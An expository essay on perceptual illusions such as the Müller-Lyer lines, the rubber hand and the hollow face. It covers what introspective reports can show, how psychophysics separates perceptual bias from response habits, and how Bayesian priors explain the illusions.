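# Perceptual illusions and the limits of introspection as evidence about how the mind represents the world

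## What an illusion is and what a report of experience can show

A perceptual illusion occurs when people systematically perceive something as different from how it is. Illusions occur in sight, hearing and touch. Psychologists have studied them since the nineteenth century, largely because systematic errors are a good clue to how accurate perception works. Most of the evidence starts with people reporting to an experimenter what they see or hear. The study of illusions therefore raises an older question about introspection, the means by which people learn about their own current mental states. How much does a sincere report of experience establish, and about what?

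The standard example is a drawing that the German psychiatrist Franz Carl Müller-Lyer published in 1889. It shows two horizontal lines of the same length, one above the other. At each end of the top line, a pair of short fins opens outwards, like the feathers on an arrow. The fins on the bottom line fold back over it, so that each end looks like an arrowhead. To most people the top line looks clearly longer, and the vision scientist Cavanagh (2025) notes in *Unconscious Inference* that knowing the lines are equal does not make them look any more equal.

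The *appearance* of a thing, such as the lines, is how it looks, sounds or feels to a perceiver, whatever it is actually like. An *introspective report* is a person's statement about their own current or just-past mental state, offered as known from the inside. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010) gives three minimum conditions for introspection: it yields judgements about the mind and not the outside world, about one's own mind only, and about what is happening now or has only just happened. "The top line looks longer to me" can meet all three. But a person who has only read about the figure might correctly say "it would look longer to me", and that would be a prediction from a textbook, which a well-read friend could make for them.

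### Error or conflict

The older definition of an illusion as an error is still in everyday use. WRVO's *Optical illusions are a brain feature, not a bug* (2025), a public-radio explainer, describes illusions as experiences that the brain creates and that do not match physical reality. On Cavanagh's account, by contrast, people see something as an illusion when perception and cognition disagree. For example, two lines look unequal to a viewer who knows from measuring them with a ruler that they are equal.

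The two definitions usually apply to the same cases, but not always. A child who has never measured the lines sees the top one as longer and believes it is. This is an error, but it involves no conflict in the child's mind. If a friend wrongly assures you that two sticks are the same length, and you see that they differ, there is a conflict but no perceptual error.

The psychologist Zavagno (2023), in *Illusion as a Cognitive Clash Rooted in Perception*, wants to drop the notion of error, asking "Erroneous with respect to what?" One of his examples is a grey patch that looks lighter on a black background than on a white one. Researchers measure the supposed error by having people match each patch to a chip on a standard scale of greys. But people make that match by eye, so the standard is itself an appearance. He also asks why, if illusions are errors and the visual system aims at accuracy,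 it does not learn from them and correct itself.

His first objection is strong for lightness but much weaker for length, because measuring a line with a ruler does not depend on how long the line looks. His second shows only that the system fails to correct some of its errors, which is compatible with their being errors. *The Nature of Illusions* (Tyler, 2022) quotes Richard Gregory, who did much to make illusions a serious subject, as calling it "extraordinarily hard" to define them satisfactorily. The error definition is more useful for judging evidence because it provides something to measure, but the conflict definition better describes what it is like to notice an illusion.

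### Four claims in one report

A viewer who says "the top line is longer" may be describing the ink on the paper or, loosely, their visual experience. Experimenters have long asked about both, telling people to report either whether a light flashed or whether they had a visual experience of a flash. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that these instructions seem very similar but that the difference sometimes matters, as it does with known illusions. Someone familiar with the Müller-Lyer figure will say "neither" when asked which line is longer and "the top one" when asked which looks longer, and both answers are correct.

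People also use reports to support more ambitious claims about what experience is like overall and about what produced it.

| Kind of claim | Example | What would test it | What the illusion tells us |
|---|---|---|---|
| About the world | "The top line is longer" | A ruler | It is false |
| About appearance | "The top line looks longer" | The viewer's choices and adjustments over many trials | It is true for most viewers |
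| About the general character of experience | "I always see a whole figure sharply at once" | Tests of what the viewer can make out away from the point of gaze | Nothing either way |
| About process | "It looks longer because my eyes travel further along it" | Experiments that vary the figure and record eye movements | Nothing either way |

Claims about the general character of experience are easy to mistake for claims about appearance because both concern experience, but they cover more. In *The Unreliability of Naive Introspection*, the philosopher Schwitzgebel (2007) finds that most people he asks believe a fairly wide stretch of their desk, perhaps a square foot, looks clear to them at once. He suspects that they look at the stapler, then the pen, then the grain of the wood, moving their eyes each time, and conclude that everything was clear at the same time. If he is right, their general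 claim was false even though it was built on true reports about appearance.

Claims about process go wrong in another way. A viewer who says that the eyes travel further along the top line is offering a hypothesis about why the line looks as it does, and its look supports any rival hypothesis that predicts it equally well. In 1977 Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, probably the most cited sceptics about self-knowledge in psychology, argued that people have poor access to the causes of their own judgements and behaviour. Yet even they held, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that people can know their current sensations with "near certainty".

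An ordinary illusion is an error about the world and does not by itself show an error about experience, so the fact that our senses deceive us does not establish that introspection must too. If anything, the standard case for the illusion relies on people getting their experience right. Researchers believe the lines look unequal on the evidence that viewers say so and set the lines to different lengths when trying to make them look the same. If all those viewers were wrong about how the lines looked to them, there might be no difference between apparent and actual length to explain.

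A tempting view at the other extreme is that claims about appearance cannot be false. On this view, I may be wrong that the top line *is* longer, but if I sincerely say that it *appears* longer, I cannot be wrong.

Schwitzgebel answers that "appears" has two senses. "It appears to me that the Democrats are headed for defeat" is a hedged opinion about an election and implies nothing about the speaker's sensory experience. "The top line appears longer", said by someone who knows the lines are equal, describes a visual experience rather than giving an opinion about the lines, and that description can be wrong. He asks the reader to imagine looking at a perfect cross after hearing that there may be a "horizontal-vertical illusion" that affects how long its two lines look. People can hesitate and change their minds about whether they experience the illusion. They might overlook a small illusion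 they do experience or, influenced by a theory, report one they don't.

Schwitzgebel argues from a plausible case and does not offer an experiment in which someone makes the mistake. The case is still enough to refute the claim that appearance reports are true by definition. How much doubt it casts on a particular report depends on the size of the effect. He grants that some features of visual experience, such as the redness of a bright red object in good light, are hard to get wrong. The apparent difference in length between the Müller-Lyer lines is plain enough to most viewers that it is hard to get wrong too.

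### Why perception has to go beyond its signal

Errors like these are less surprising given that the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, receives a flat image of a scene that has depth. An upright pole one metre tall, ten metres away and centred at eye level, fills an angle of about 5.7 degrees at the eye. So does a two-metre pole at twenty metres, or a ten-metre pole at a hundred. One retinal image fits endlessly many scenes, because at any distance a pole one tenth as tall as that distance would give an image of the same size, as would some poles that lean towards or away from the viewer.

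The same problem arises with light. The amount that reaches the eye from a surface depends on how much light falls on the surface and what share of it is reflected. A card that reflects 80 per cent of the light under a dim lamp sends the same amount to the eye as a card that reflects 40 per cent under a lamp twice as bright. Cavanagh gives the example of a dark region in a picture, which may be a shadow, a hole, dark hair or clothing.

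The Ames room demonstrates this ambiguity. Its back wall is slanted, but through one peephole the room looks rectangular, and two identical objects placed along the wall appear very different in size. Through another peephole, according to Zavagno, the viewer sees the slanted wall and two objects of equal size. The light reaching the first peephole is equally consistent with a crooked room and a rectangular one, but the viewer sees only the rectangular one, so something other than the light determines which room the viewer sees.

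The American psychologist James Gibson rejected this way of setting up the problem. He held that the light in a natural scene, especially for an observer who moves about, is rich enough to specify what is there without any inference, and that misperceptions arise when the information is poor or distorted, as it often is in laboratories and pictures. The second peephole gives him some support, since a change of viewpoint exposes the trick. Cavanagh replies that visual information is rarely enough to rule out all but one interpretation, and that nobody has given a convincing account of how direct perception would work in the brain. Gibson's view also has trouble with pictures that flip between two readings while the image stays the same. His point is a fair warning against treating a still drawing as typical of everyday seeing, but it does not explain how people see one definite scene when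 the light is consistent with several.

The best-known account of how they do so is *unconscious inference*, the idea that perception draws conclusions from sensory signals and assumptions without the perceiver's knowledge. Cavanagh traces it to Ibn al-Haytham, more than 800 years before Hermann von Helmholtz, the German physicist and physiologist with whom it is usually associated. In *The Facts of Perception*, a lecture of 1878, Helmholtz described the inference as having two premises. The major premise is a rule learned from many past experiences, now forgotten, and the minor premise is a new sense impression. In an example from his physiology, a blow on the eyeball excites the optic nerve, which produces a sensation of light whatever excites it. The major premise is that such signals have nearly always come from light in front of the eyes, and the minor premise is the new signal, so the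 person sees a flash even in a dark room. Helmholtz compared the process to knowing one's native language, which adults understand without effort and without remembering the examples that taught them. He later avoided the phrase "unconscious inference" because Schopenhauer and his followers had used it for an idea he thought obscure and unjustified.

Whether people learn these rules, as Helmholtz believed, is a separate question. For reports of experience, it matters that people become aware of the conclusion but not the premises. Cavanagh estimates that the visual system has between a tenth and a third of a second to do this work before the person is aware of seeing anything. He argues that if the work were conscious, it would be too slow and would bury every percept in details of how the visual system arrived at it.

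The conclusions also don't always follow what the person knows. In one of Cavanagh's pictures, a blue rectangle hides the middle of what could be two horses, with a head visible on one side and hindquarters on the other. The outlines of the back and belly line up across the gap, so viewers see a single, very long horse, although they have never seen a real one that long. The word "inference" describes the job more than it explains how the brain does it, and Cavanagh says that researchers know very little about how these inferences operate.

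### From a report to a conclusion

This suggests that anyone using a report as evidence should first measure the effect. "Looks longer" could mean slightly longer or longer by a quarter of the line, and a viewer might say "longer" because they have seen the figure in a book and know the expected answer. The next step is to explain the effect by working out which assumptions would produce one of that size and direction. At this stage, claims about process need support from experiments that vary the conditions.

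The third step is to check the report against something that does not depend on it. Sackur (2026), in *Introspection*, shows why this is needed by recalling early psychologists' dispute over whether people have thoughts without any sensory imagery. Both camps treated the question as empirical but relied only on introspective evidence, and the debate became "my introspection against yours". Cognitive scientists now use such reports as data without taking them at face value. Sackur writes that when a person's account of a mental process conflicts with the best model based on behaviour and the brain, they side with the model and try to learn from the conflict.

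The last step is to decide which of the four claims the report supports, and the right check depends on the claim. Measuring the lines with a ruler can refute "the top line is longer", but to test whether the top line looks longer, an experimenter needs a way to measure how long it appears to the observer.

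## How to measure an illusion and tell seeing from answering

The simplest way to measure how long a line looks is to have an observer match it with another line. In the *method of adjustment*, the observer sees a 100 mm line with outward fins next to a plain line, and changes the length of the plain one until the two look equal. The plain line's length at that setting is called the *point of subjective equality*. If it is 112 mm, the finned line looks 12 mm longer than it is, an illusion of 12 per cent.

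Any one setting is a little off, so experimenters average many of them, starting the plain line sometimes much too long and sometimes much too short. They also need a baseline, which they get by having the person match one plain line to another. If someone sets a plain line to 101 mm to match another of 100 mm, that 1 mm error has nothing to do with fins, so the fins account for only 11 of the 12 mm.

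Adjustment leaves it to the observer to decide when the lines are equal enough. Morgan, Melmoth and Solomon (2013), in *Linking hypotheses underlying Class A and Class B methods*, point out that people must have some rule for this, because otherwise they would go on adjusting for ever. Forced choice removes the decision. The experimenter picks the length of the plain line on each trial, and the observer has to say which line is longer, with "equal" not allowed. Over several hundred trials, an observer might answer like this:

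| Length of the plain line | Trials on which the observer calls the plain line longer |
|---|---|
| 104 mm | 2% |
| 108 mm | 16% |
| 112 mm | 50% |
| 116 mm | 84% |
| 120 mm | 98% |

These answers form an S-shaped *psychometric curve* when plotted. Its midpoint, where the observer chooses each line equally often, is the point of subjective equality, again 112 mm. Its slope shows how finely the observer can tell lengths apart. Researchers usually express the slope as σ, the distance between the 50 and 84 per cent points, which is 4 mm here. A more precise observer might have a σ of 2 mm, and so a steeper curve, but an illusion of the same size.

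The midpoint is harder to interpret than the slope. An illusion is always measured as a bias, and a bias can come from how things look or from how the observer chooses an answer. An experimenter can test how finely an animal tells lengths apart by rewarding correct answers, but in an illusion the experimenter wants to know which line looks longer, and the correct answer depends on which line is longer. Morgan, Melmoth and Solomon imagine training a pigeon to peck the longer of two lines and then showing it the Müller-Lyer figure. If it pecks the line with outward fins, it may only have learned to peck whichever figure has the larger outline.

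### Sensitivity and the criterion

Signal detection theory, which took its modern form in the early 1950s, separates how well people can tell two situations apart from how readily they give one of the answers. Suppose a faint light flashes on half the trials and the observer says "yes" or "no" each time. The theory assumes that every trial produces some internal evidence for a flash, and that the amount varies randomly but is higher on average when the light flashes. The observer says "yes" whenever the evidence exceeds a cut-off, called the *criterion*. A "yes" is a hit if the light flashed and a false alarm if it didn't.

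From the hit rate H and the false-alarm rate FA, researchers calculate two numbers:

d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½[z(H) + z(FA)]

The function z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, so 50 per cent becomes 0, 84 per cent becomes about 1 and 16 per cent about −1. *Sensitivity*, d′, is the distance between the average evidence on flash trials and on blank trials. The value of c shows where the cut-off lies relative to the halfway point between those averages. It is positive for people who are reluctant to say "yes" and negative for people who say it readily.

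Imagine two subjects, Ana and Ben. Ana says "yes" to 84 per cent of the flashes and 16 per cent of the blanks, so her d′ is 1 − (−1) = 2 and her c is 0. Ben is cautious and says "yes" to only 50 per cent of the flashes and 2 per cent of the blanks. Since z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.02) is about −2, his d′ is also about 2, but his c is about 1. They see the flashes equally well, although Ben reports far fewer of them. Their percentage-correct scores, 84 for Ana and 74 for Ben, would wrongly suggest that Ana sees better. The entry on the theory in OECS, an online encyclopedia of cognitive science, warns against relying on percentage correct because it mixes sensitivity with bias.

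A change in what people see can alter c and leave d′ unchanged, so d′ cannot be treated as the measure of seeing and c as the measure of answering. Witt, Taylor and colleagues show this in *Signal detection measures cannot distinguish perceptual biases from response biases* by simulating ten observers who call 5 cm and 7 cm lines "long" or "short". The fins changed only perceived length, with outward fins increasing it and inward fins decreasing it, and the cut-off stayed at 6 cm. This changed c but not d′. Outward fins make both long and short lines look longer, so they produce more hits and more false alarms, just as a greater willingness to say "long" would.

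This mistake has led researchers to doubtful conclusions. When two objects move towards each other and meet, people more often report that the objects bounced if a sound plays at that moment. Grove and colleagues found in 2012 that the sound changed c but not d′, and concluded that it affected people's decisions. Witt and colleagues reply that the result would be the same if the sound changed what people saw.

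### How a habit of answering can imitate an illusion

An observer who answers by an artificial rule might apply it unevenly, which would add noise and flatten the curve, so the slope could reveal a response habit. Morgan, Dillenburger and colleagues (2011) tested this in *Observers can voluntarily shift their psychometric functions without losing sensitivity*, using three fuzzy dots in a row, shown for a fifth of a second. Observers had to say whether the middle dot was above or below the line through the other two. In some sessions, they were told to answer correctly when the direction was clear but always to press the same button when unsure.

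The curves moved sideways and kept their slope. For one observer, the midpoint shifted by about 1.6 per cent of the distance between dots, while σ rose from 2.1 to 2.3 per cent, which was not a statistically significant change. In another experiment, the researchers based their feedback on a false zero point, and in four of five cases observers learned to use it without a significant loss of precision. There were only three observers, and two of them wrote the paper, but that is enough to show that people can shift their answers in this way without a significant loss of precision.

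The rule works so smoothly because pressing "up" whenever unsure amounts to moving the cut-off. An observer who needs strong evidence before answering "down" will say "up" more often at every dot position that leaves any doubt. The whole curve shifts, as it would if the dot looked higher than it was.

Small shifts are therefore suspect. Morgan, Dillenburger and colleagues discuss a 2010 experiment by Winawer and colleagues in which people imagined a moving pattern and then tended to judge real dots as moving the opposite way. The shift was less than 30 per cent of σ, well within the range that a habit could produce. Winawer and colleagues had anticipated this objection by putting a delay between the imagining and the test, reasoning that a real after-effect would fade. But the volunteers might also have expected it to fade, particularly if they had studied psychology.

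In the finned-line example, the shift is 12 mm and σ is 4 mm. To produce that curve without any illusion, an observer would have to call a plain line of 108 mm shorter than a finned line of 100 mm on 84 per cent of trials, even though it looked clearly longer. A rule for doubtful cases could not produce those answers, so the observer would have to be deliberately misreporting. Morgan, Melmoth and Solomon also remark that when a large audience gasps at a strong illusion, a subtle change in everyone's criterion is an unlikely explanation.

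### Designs that separate the two

For weaker effects, the experiment has to reveal the habit or keep it from affecting the results. Catch trials are the simplest precaution. They contain nothing to report, so the share of "yes" answers on them gives a false-alarm rate, which is why *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, a very large study of objects that people fail to notice, included trials without any object. In a study of line length, the equivalent is a pair of plain, equal lines.

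A preference for a particular button or word is also fairly easy to detect. In *Decoupling sensory from decisional choice biases in perceptual decision making*, Linares, Aguilar-Lleyda and López-Moliner had people make the same simple discrimination under two sets of instructions that linked what they perceived to different responses. A preference for one response should stay with that response when the instructions change, whereas a sensory bias should stay with the stimulus.

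*Rewarding animals based on their subjective percepts* (2025) describes a way to subtract the habit. The experimenter mixes neutral trials with trials that should push perception in one direction or the other. If outward fins shift the midpoint by 12 mm, inward fins by −8 mm and no fins by 2 mm, the habit accounts for 2 mm and the fins for 10 mm in each direction. The calculation assumes that the habit is the same in all three conditions. This is reasonable if the habit is a preference for the left-hand button, but not if observers recognise the figure and know which answer goes with which fins.

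A cleverer design has people compare two stimuli that are both subject to the illusion. In a version that Matjaž Jogan and Alan Stocker published in 2014, the observer judges which of the two looks closer to a third. Suppose the third is a plain 104 mm line, and the other two have outward fins and are 90 and 100 mm long. Someone who saw every line at its true length would choose the 100 mm line, which is only 4 mm off. To someone with a 12 per cent illusion, the finned lines look about 101 and 112 mm long, so the 90 mm line is the better match. A habit of favouring outward fins cannot produce this choice, because both candidates have them.

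Morgan, Melmoth and Solomon applied similar reasoning to the effect of a tilted frame, which makes an upright rod inside it look tilted the other way to some people. If the experimenter shows one pair of dots and asks which way it leans, an observer can imitate the effect by guessing "opposite to the frame". The researchers instead showed two pairs of dots, one after the other, and asked which was closer to vertical, varying the base tilt from trial to trial. With this method, no simple guessing rule gives the same pattern of answers as the illusion. An observer might still fake that pattern deliberately, but would have to be determined and well informed.

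The wording of the question matters too, since people may say how things are when the experimenter is asking how they look. Firestone and Scholl (2016), in *Cognition does not affect perception*, discuss a report that people who throw a heavy ball at a target then judge the target to be further away than people who throw a light ball. In 2009, Woods and colleagues repeated the experiment, asking some people to estimate how far away the target "visually appears" and others how far away they felt it was, "taking all nonvisual factors into account". Only the second group showed the effect of the heavy ball, which suggests that throwing it changed what people thought about the distance but not how it looked.

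Firestone and Scholl's test is named after the painter El Greco, whose figures are oddly elongated. Some critics once thought he had an astigmatism that stretched everything he saw. But he would have seen his canvas stretched too, so a figure painted to match his view of the sitter would have had normal proportions. A distortion that affects the measuring device as much as the thing measured should cancel out.

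Firestone and Scholl applied this test to a finding that people who recall an unethical deed rate the room they are in as darker. They replaced the original experiment's numerical scale with a row of grey patches. If the room really looked darker, the patches should have looked darker too, and the effect should have disappeared. People still chose a darker patch. Firestone and Scholl also tested a claim that holding a wide rod makes a doorway look narrower. The effect again persisted when people matched the doorway's width using a second, adjustable doorway instead of the original tape measure.

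An effect that survives in this way is hard to explain as a change in appearance. But the argument assumes that the distortion is equally strong on both sides. A mood that darkened walls more than small patches would leave some difference. Cancelling out also doesn't prove that an effect is perceptual. Still, the Müller-Lyer illusion should cancel out. If someone adjusts a finned line to match a 100 mm line with identical fins, they should set it to about 100 mm, since both look too long by the same amount.

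### The rubber hand and the power of suggestion

Everything so far assumes that how things look to people is separate from how they answer. Suggestion makes this less clear, because what people expect may change what they feel. The main dispute about this is over the rubber hand illusion, which Matthew Botvinick and Jonathan Cohen introduced in 1998.

Christos, Mulholland and colleagues (2025) describe the basic procedure in *The curious transference of sensations in the ‘mismatched-palm’ rubber hand illusion*. The participant's left hand lies palm down on a table, out of sight, with a left rubber hand in view in front of them. The experimenter touches both hands at the same time. Most people come to feel that the rubber hand is theirs and that the touch is happening on it. The usual explanation is multisensory integration, in which the brain treats the seen touch and the felt touch as one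 event and places it where the person sees it. As a control, the experimenter strokes the two hands out of time with each other, and people report much less ownership.

*The rubber hand illusion questionnaire* (2024) lists three common measures. Participants rate statements about their experience, they point to where they think their hidden hand is, and experimenters record how much the participants' skin conductance rises when something threatens the rubber hand. Researchers call the pointing error *proprioceptive drift*.

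Participants can easily guess what result is expected. Psychologists call the cues that reveal the experimenter's expectations *demand characteristics*. Firestone and Scholl give a clear example from another field, in which people wearing a heavy backpack judged hills to be steeper. The effect vanished when Durgin and colleagues told participants that the backpack held monitoring equipment.

Peter Lush and colleagues at the University of Sussex suspected a similar but less superficial effect in the rubber hand illusion. They measured hypnotisability, or how strongly a person responds to imaginative suggestions, in 353 people who also went through the rubber hand procedure. According to the Sussex group's own account, NeuroBanter's *What's up with the rubber hand illusion?* (2020), more hypnotisable people reported substantially more ownership, and hypnotisability also correlated with drift.

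The group proposes that these people have more *phenomenological control*, an ability to change their actual experience to fit what a situation calls for. It does not think they were pretending. On this view, a person who says "it feels like my hand" may be accurately reporting how things seem to them, even though expectation produced the feeling. Any of the designs for catching a response habit could miss this, because the experience itself has changed.

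*Trait phenomenological control predicts experience of mirror synaesthesia and the rubber hand* (2020) claims that suggestion explains the illusion "at least partially", but Lush and colleagues acknowledge that they do not directly show anything beyond a correlation. In a University of Sussex announcement the same year, *New paper points the finger at the Rubber Hand Illusion*, Lush went further and said that existing reports could be *entirely* due to suggestion. The evidence does not rule this out, but a correlation between people cannot establish it.

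Ehrsson, Fotopoulou and colleagues (2022), in *No specific relationship between hypnotic suggestibility and the rubber hand illusion*, reanalysed the data and disagreed. The word "specific" matters because suggestible people might agree more with any odd statement about their hand, whatever the timing of the strokes. That would raise agreement in both conditions, but the difference between them, the usual measure of the illusion, would not depend on suggestibility. Slater and Ehrsson (2022), in *Multisensory Integration Dominates Hypnotisability and Expectations in the Rubber Hand Illusion*, analysed data from the same 353 people with Bayesian statistics and concluded that multisensory integration was the larger influence.

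Lush and Seth (2022) stood by the original interpretation. The Sussex group's best argument is that the control condition does not control for expectation. In the two studies in *Hypothesis awareness confounds asynchronous control conditions in indirect measures*, people expected synchronous strokes to have stronger effects than asynchronous ones. Subtracting one condition from the other therefore removes a general tendency to agree but leaves any effect of the difference in expectation. People's expectations also differed for the indirect measures, so drift and skin conductance are not the neutral checks they seem to be.

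Signal detection theory does not settle whether an illusion changes what people perceive or only how they answer. Lanfranco, Chancel and Ehrsson (2024), in *Texture congruence modulates perceptual bias but not sensitivity to visuotactile stimulation*, found that matching textures changed people's bias during the illusion but not their sensitivity. They call the bias perceptual, and it may be, but as Witt and colleagues argue, a change in bias alone cannot show where the bias comes from.

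*Embodiment of an artificial limb in mice* (2025) reports that mice shifted their pupils towards a threatened artificial limb more, and for longer, after synchronous strokes than after asynchronous ones. Mice presumably have no theory about what the experimenter wants, so this is good evidence that the timing of touch has some effect without expectation. It doesn't show whether the mice feel that the limb belongs to them, for much the same reason that a pigeon's pecking can't show how long a line looks to it.

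On the other side, the preprint *Reversing the rubber hand illusion with demand characteristics and phenomenological control* describes using demand characteristics to reverse the usual effect. If expectation can do that, it is strong enough to affect results in the ordinary experiment. But this does not show that expectation produces the ordinary effect. Similarly, Morgan's observers could move their curves at will, but that did not show that the Müller-Lyer illusion is a habit of answering.

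Suggestion now seems likely to play a partial role. *Virtual reality in functional neurological disorder* (2024), a review by researchers outside the dispute, calls the link with suggestibility weak but accepts that suggestion has some influence. The size of that influence is still an open question. To measure it, experimenters need to compare two conditions in which people expect the same thing and only the timing of the touch differs. Stroking out of time does not provide such a comparison.

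## How to infer the visual system's assumptions from an illusion

Once an experimenter has measured an illusion and ruled out people's answering habits as the cause, its size and direction are clues to what the visual system assumes. Helmholtz had no way to calculate how large an error a given assumption would produce, but vision scientists now do this with Bayes' rule, a formula from probability theory for combining new evidence with how likely each possibility already was.

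Take the speed of a striped pattern drifting across a screen. Let v be its true speed and m the speed that the eye and brain register on one occasion, which will be a little off because nerve signals are noisy. Bayes' rule is then

p(v | m) ∝ p(m | v) × p(v)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". The last term, p(v), is the *prior*: how likely the visual system treats each speed as being before the signal arrives. The term p(m | v) is the *likelihood*: how probable this signal would be at each possible speed. Multiplying them gives the *posterior*, or how probable each speed is given the signal. In the simplest models, people see the speed at which the posterior peaks. The rule extends to several signals at once, such as sight and sound, but one is enough to produce an illusion.

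### The pull of the prior

Suppose that the measurement m varies around the true speed in a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and that the prior is a bell curve centred on zero with standard deviation σp. Such a prior treats slow movement as more likely than fast movement. *A General Framework for Inferring Bayesian Ideal Observer Models from Psychophysical Data* describes this Gaussian case as the straightforward way to build such a model. The posterior is

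p(v | m) ∝ exp[−(m − v)²/2σ²] × exp[−v²/2σp²]

It peaks where the two exponents add up to the largest value. Setting the derivative to zero gives (m − v)/σ² = v/σp², and solving for v gives the estimate:

estimate = m × σp²/(σp² + σ²)

The multiplier is always below 1, so the estimate is slower than the measurement. If a pattern moves at 10 degrees of visual angle per second (°/s), the measurements average 10°/s. With a prior width of 5 and noise of 2, the average estimate is 10 × 25/29, or about 8.6°/s. If the noise rises to 5, the average estimate falls to 10 × 25/50, or 5.0°/s. The noisier signal makes the same pattern look much slower, even though the prior hasn't changed.

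Estimating speed this way reduces error overall if slow speeds are more common. With noise of 5, an observer who treated every measurement as the true speed would have an average squared error of 25. Using the formula halves it to 12.5, as long as the speeds the observer encounters follow the prior. However, the formula also produces a predictable error for anything that moves unusually fast.

One illusion is not enough to identify an assumption, because only the ratio of σ to σp matters in the formula. A prior width of 10 with noise of 4, for example, also gives 8.6°/s. A strong assumption with a good signal could therefore produce the same illusion as a weak assumption with a poor signal.

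### Why faint patterns look slow

People tend to see a low-contrast pattern, whose light and dark stripes differ only slightly, as moving more slowly than a high-contrast one. This may be why drivers speed up in fog. Weiss, Simoncelli and Adelson explain the illusion in *Motion illusions as optimal percepts* (2002) with a prior for slow motion. A low-contrast pattern carries less information about its speed, so the likelihood is broader and the prior has more influence on the speed people see.

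The same assumption explains some errors of direction. When a thin rhombus moves horizontally, people see it moving horizontally at high contrast but diagonally at low contrast, whereas a fat rhombus seems to move horizontally at both. A straight edge reveals only the part of its motion at right angles to it, so each edge is compatible with a range of velocities. The edges of a fat rhombus point in very different directions, so together they leave little doubt about its velocity. Those of a thin rhombus are nearly parallel, so many velocities remain plausible when the figure is faint. The prior favours the slower ones, which are diagonal.

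Weiss and colleagues' model has one free parameter, the ratio of σ to σp. They compared its predictions with published results on the speed of gratings and the direction of lines and overlapping gratings, and with new data from three people who watched rhombuses of varying width. They set the parameter by hand for each experiment but kept it constant across that experiment's conditions. The model reproduced the direction of the errors in all these cases. The data could have contradicted the model, because no value of the parameter makes it predict that people see the motion of thin rhombuses more accurately than that of fat ones, or the motion of faint rhombuses more accurately than that of clear ones.

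The model was less accurate in predicting how much low contrast reduces a pattern's perceived speed. In the data, perceived speed depended mainly on the ratio of the two patterns' contrasts, but the model's predictions also changed with the overall level of contrast. Weiss and colleagues could improve the fit by adding a function that converts physical contrast into perceived contrast. They also said they had no direct evidence for the prior, a bell curve they had chosen partly because it makes the mathematics easy.

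### Recovering a prior from people's choices

Stocker and Simoncelli (2006), in *Noise characteristics and prior expectations in human visual speed perception*, found a way to separate the prior from the noise. Five people looked at two drifting gratings for a second and chose the faster one, in up to 72 combinations of speed and contrast. The slope of each person's psychometric curve shows how noisy their measurements are. Once the noise is known, the midpoint shows how strongly the prior pulls, because to a good approximation

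bias = (slope of the logarithm of the prior) × σ²

Suppose σ is 2°/s and a pattern looks 1.4°/s too slow. The slope is −1.4/4, or −0.35, so around this speed the observer's visual system treats each extra degree per second as about 30 per cent less likely. Repeating this at many speeds traces out the whole prior.

For all five people, the prior was highest at the slowest speed tested and fell steadily as speed increased, though much less steeply at high speeds than a bell curve would. The model used 18 parameters per person and fitted the choices almost as well as 72 separate curves with 144 parameters. The 2002 bell-curve model did much worse, and for one person it was hardly better than chance. Three of the five people knew the purpose of the study, but it would be hard to produce such regular results across dozens of interleaved conditions by guessing what the experimenters wanted.

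### Light, shadows and faces

Shaded pictures show that people assume light comes from above. In a demonstration from Scientific American, discs that are light at the top look like eggs and discs that are light at the bottom look like cavities. If you turn the page upside down, they swap. An egg lit from above and a cavity lit from below produce the same shading, so people must rely on this assumption to see one rather than the other.

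Adams, Kerrigan and Graf (2010), in *Efficient Visual Recalibration from Either Visual or Haptic Feedback*, measured this assumption by showing people shaded discs at 24 orientations and asking whether each bulged in or out. The orientation a person most often saw as bulging out shows where their visual system assumes light comes from. The researchers then tried to change the assumption by having participants touch the discs through a device that pushed back against the finger. The shapes participants felt were consistent with light coming from 30 degrees to one side of the direction they had each assumed.

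When participants later judged discs by sight alone, their assumed direction had moved towards the trained one, and some of the change remained several days later. Participants who could also see the true depth with both eyes from the start learned much less, because they never had a wrong impression to correct. A third group, given intermittent depth information but no touch, learned as much as the first. These experiments are stronger evidence than a fitted curve, since the researchers changed the supposed assumption and what people saw changed with it.

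Edward Adelson's 1995 checker shadow illusion depends on an assumption about how surfaces and lighting combine. In the picture, a cylinder casts a soft shadow over a chequerboard. A dark square outside the shadow and a light square inside it are printed in the same grey, but the one in the shadow looks much lighter. On a real board, a dark square that reflects 20 per cent of 100 units of light would send 20 units to the eye, and so would a light square in shadow that reflects 50 per cent of 40 units. People see something closer to the difference between 20 and 50 per cent, because the visual system treats the shadow as dimmer light and compensates for it. That would be correct for a real board, even though the printed greys are identical.

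A disagreement about lighting may also explain the photograph of a dress that some people see as white and gold and others as blue and black. Murray and Adams, in *Visual Perception and Natural Illumination*, conclude that most research supports this explanation. People who see different colours in the dress also see different lighting in the picture, and they disagree much less when the picture includes strong cues to the lighting.

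In the hollow-face illusion, the inside of a mask looks like an ordinary face with the nose sticking out. Here the visual system has to choose between two shapes, so it helps to write Bayes' rule as odds:

odds after the signal = odds before the signal × strength of the evidence

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the visual system treats a normal face as 10,000 times more likely than a hollow one, and that the slight difference between the two eyes' views of a hollow mask favours a hollow face by 100 to 1. The combined odds are still 100 to 1 for a normal face, so the viewer sees a normal face. As the viewer comes closer, the difference between the eyes' views grows, and if it comes to favour a hollow face by 1,000,000 to 1, the mask should suddenly look hollow. People looking at real masks do see this switch at close range.

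In this illusion, the assumption that faces bulge outwards also conflicts with the assumption that light comes from above. A hollow mask lit from above has the shading of a normal face lit from below, and viewers usually see the face, so the assumption about faces outweighs the one about light. Harold Hill and Vicki Bruce showed in the 1990s that a hollow potato can also appear to bulge outwards, which suggests a general preference for convex shapes. But upright faces produce a stronger illusion than upside-down ones.

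### Illusory contours in the brain

In a Kanizsa figure, four black discs with a quarter cut out of each are arranged so that the cuts form the corners of a square. People see a white square on top of four whole discs, and the square's edges seem to continue across the blank paper between them. Four notched discs could line up like this by chance, but a square in front of them would make the alignment certain, so an inference based on probabilities would favour the square.

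Researchers can look for these edges in the brain because many cells in the visual cortex respond to edges in particular places. In 1984, Rüdiger von der Heydt and colleagues found cells in the second visual area of monkeys, V2, that fired when an illusory contour crossed the part of the scene each cell covers. Tai Sing Lee and My Nguyen reported in 2001 that cells in the first area, V1, also respond, but more weakly and about 30 milliseconds later than those in V2. This order suggests that later areas send signals about the missing edge back to earlier ones.

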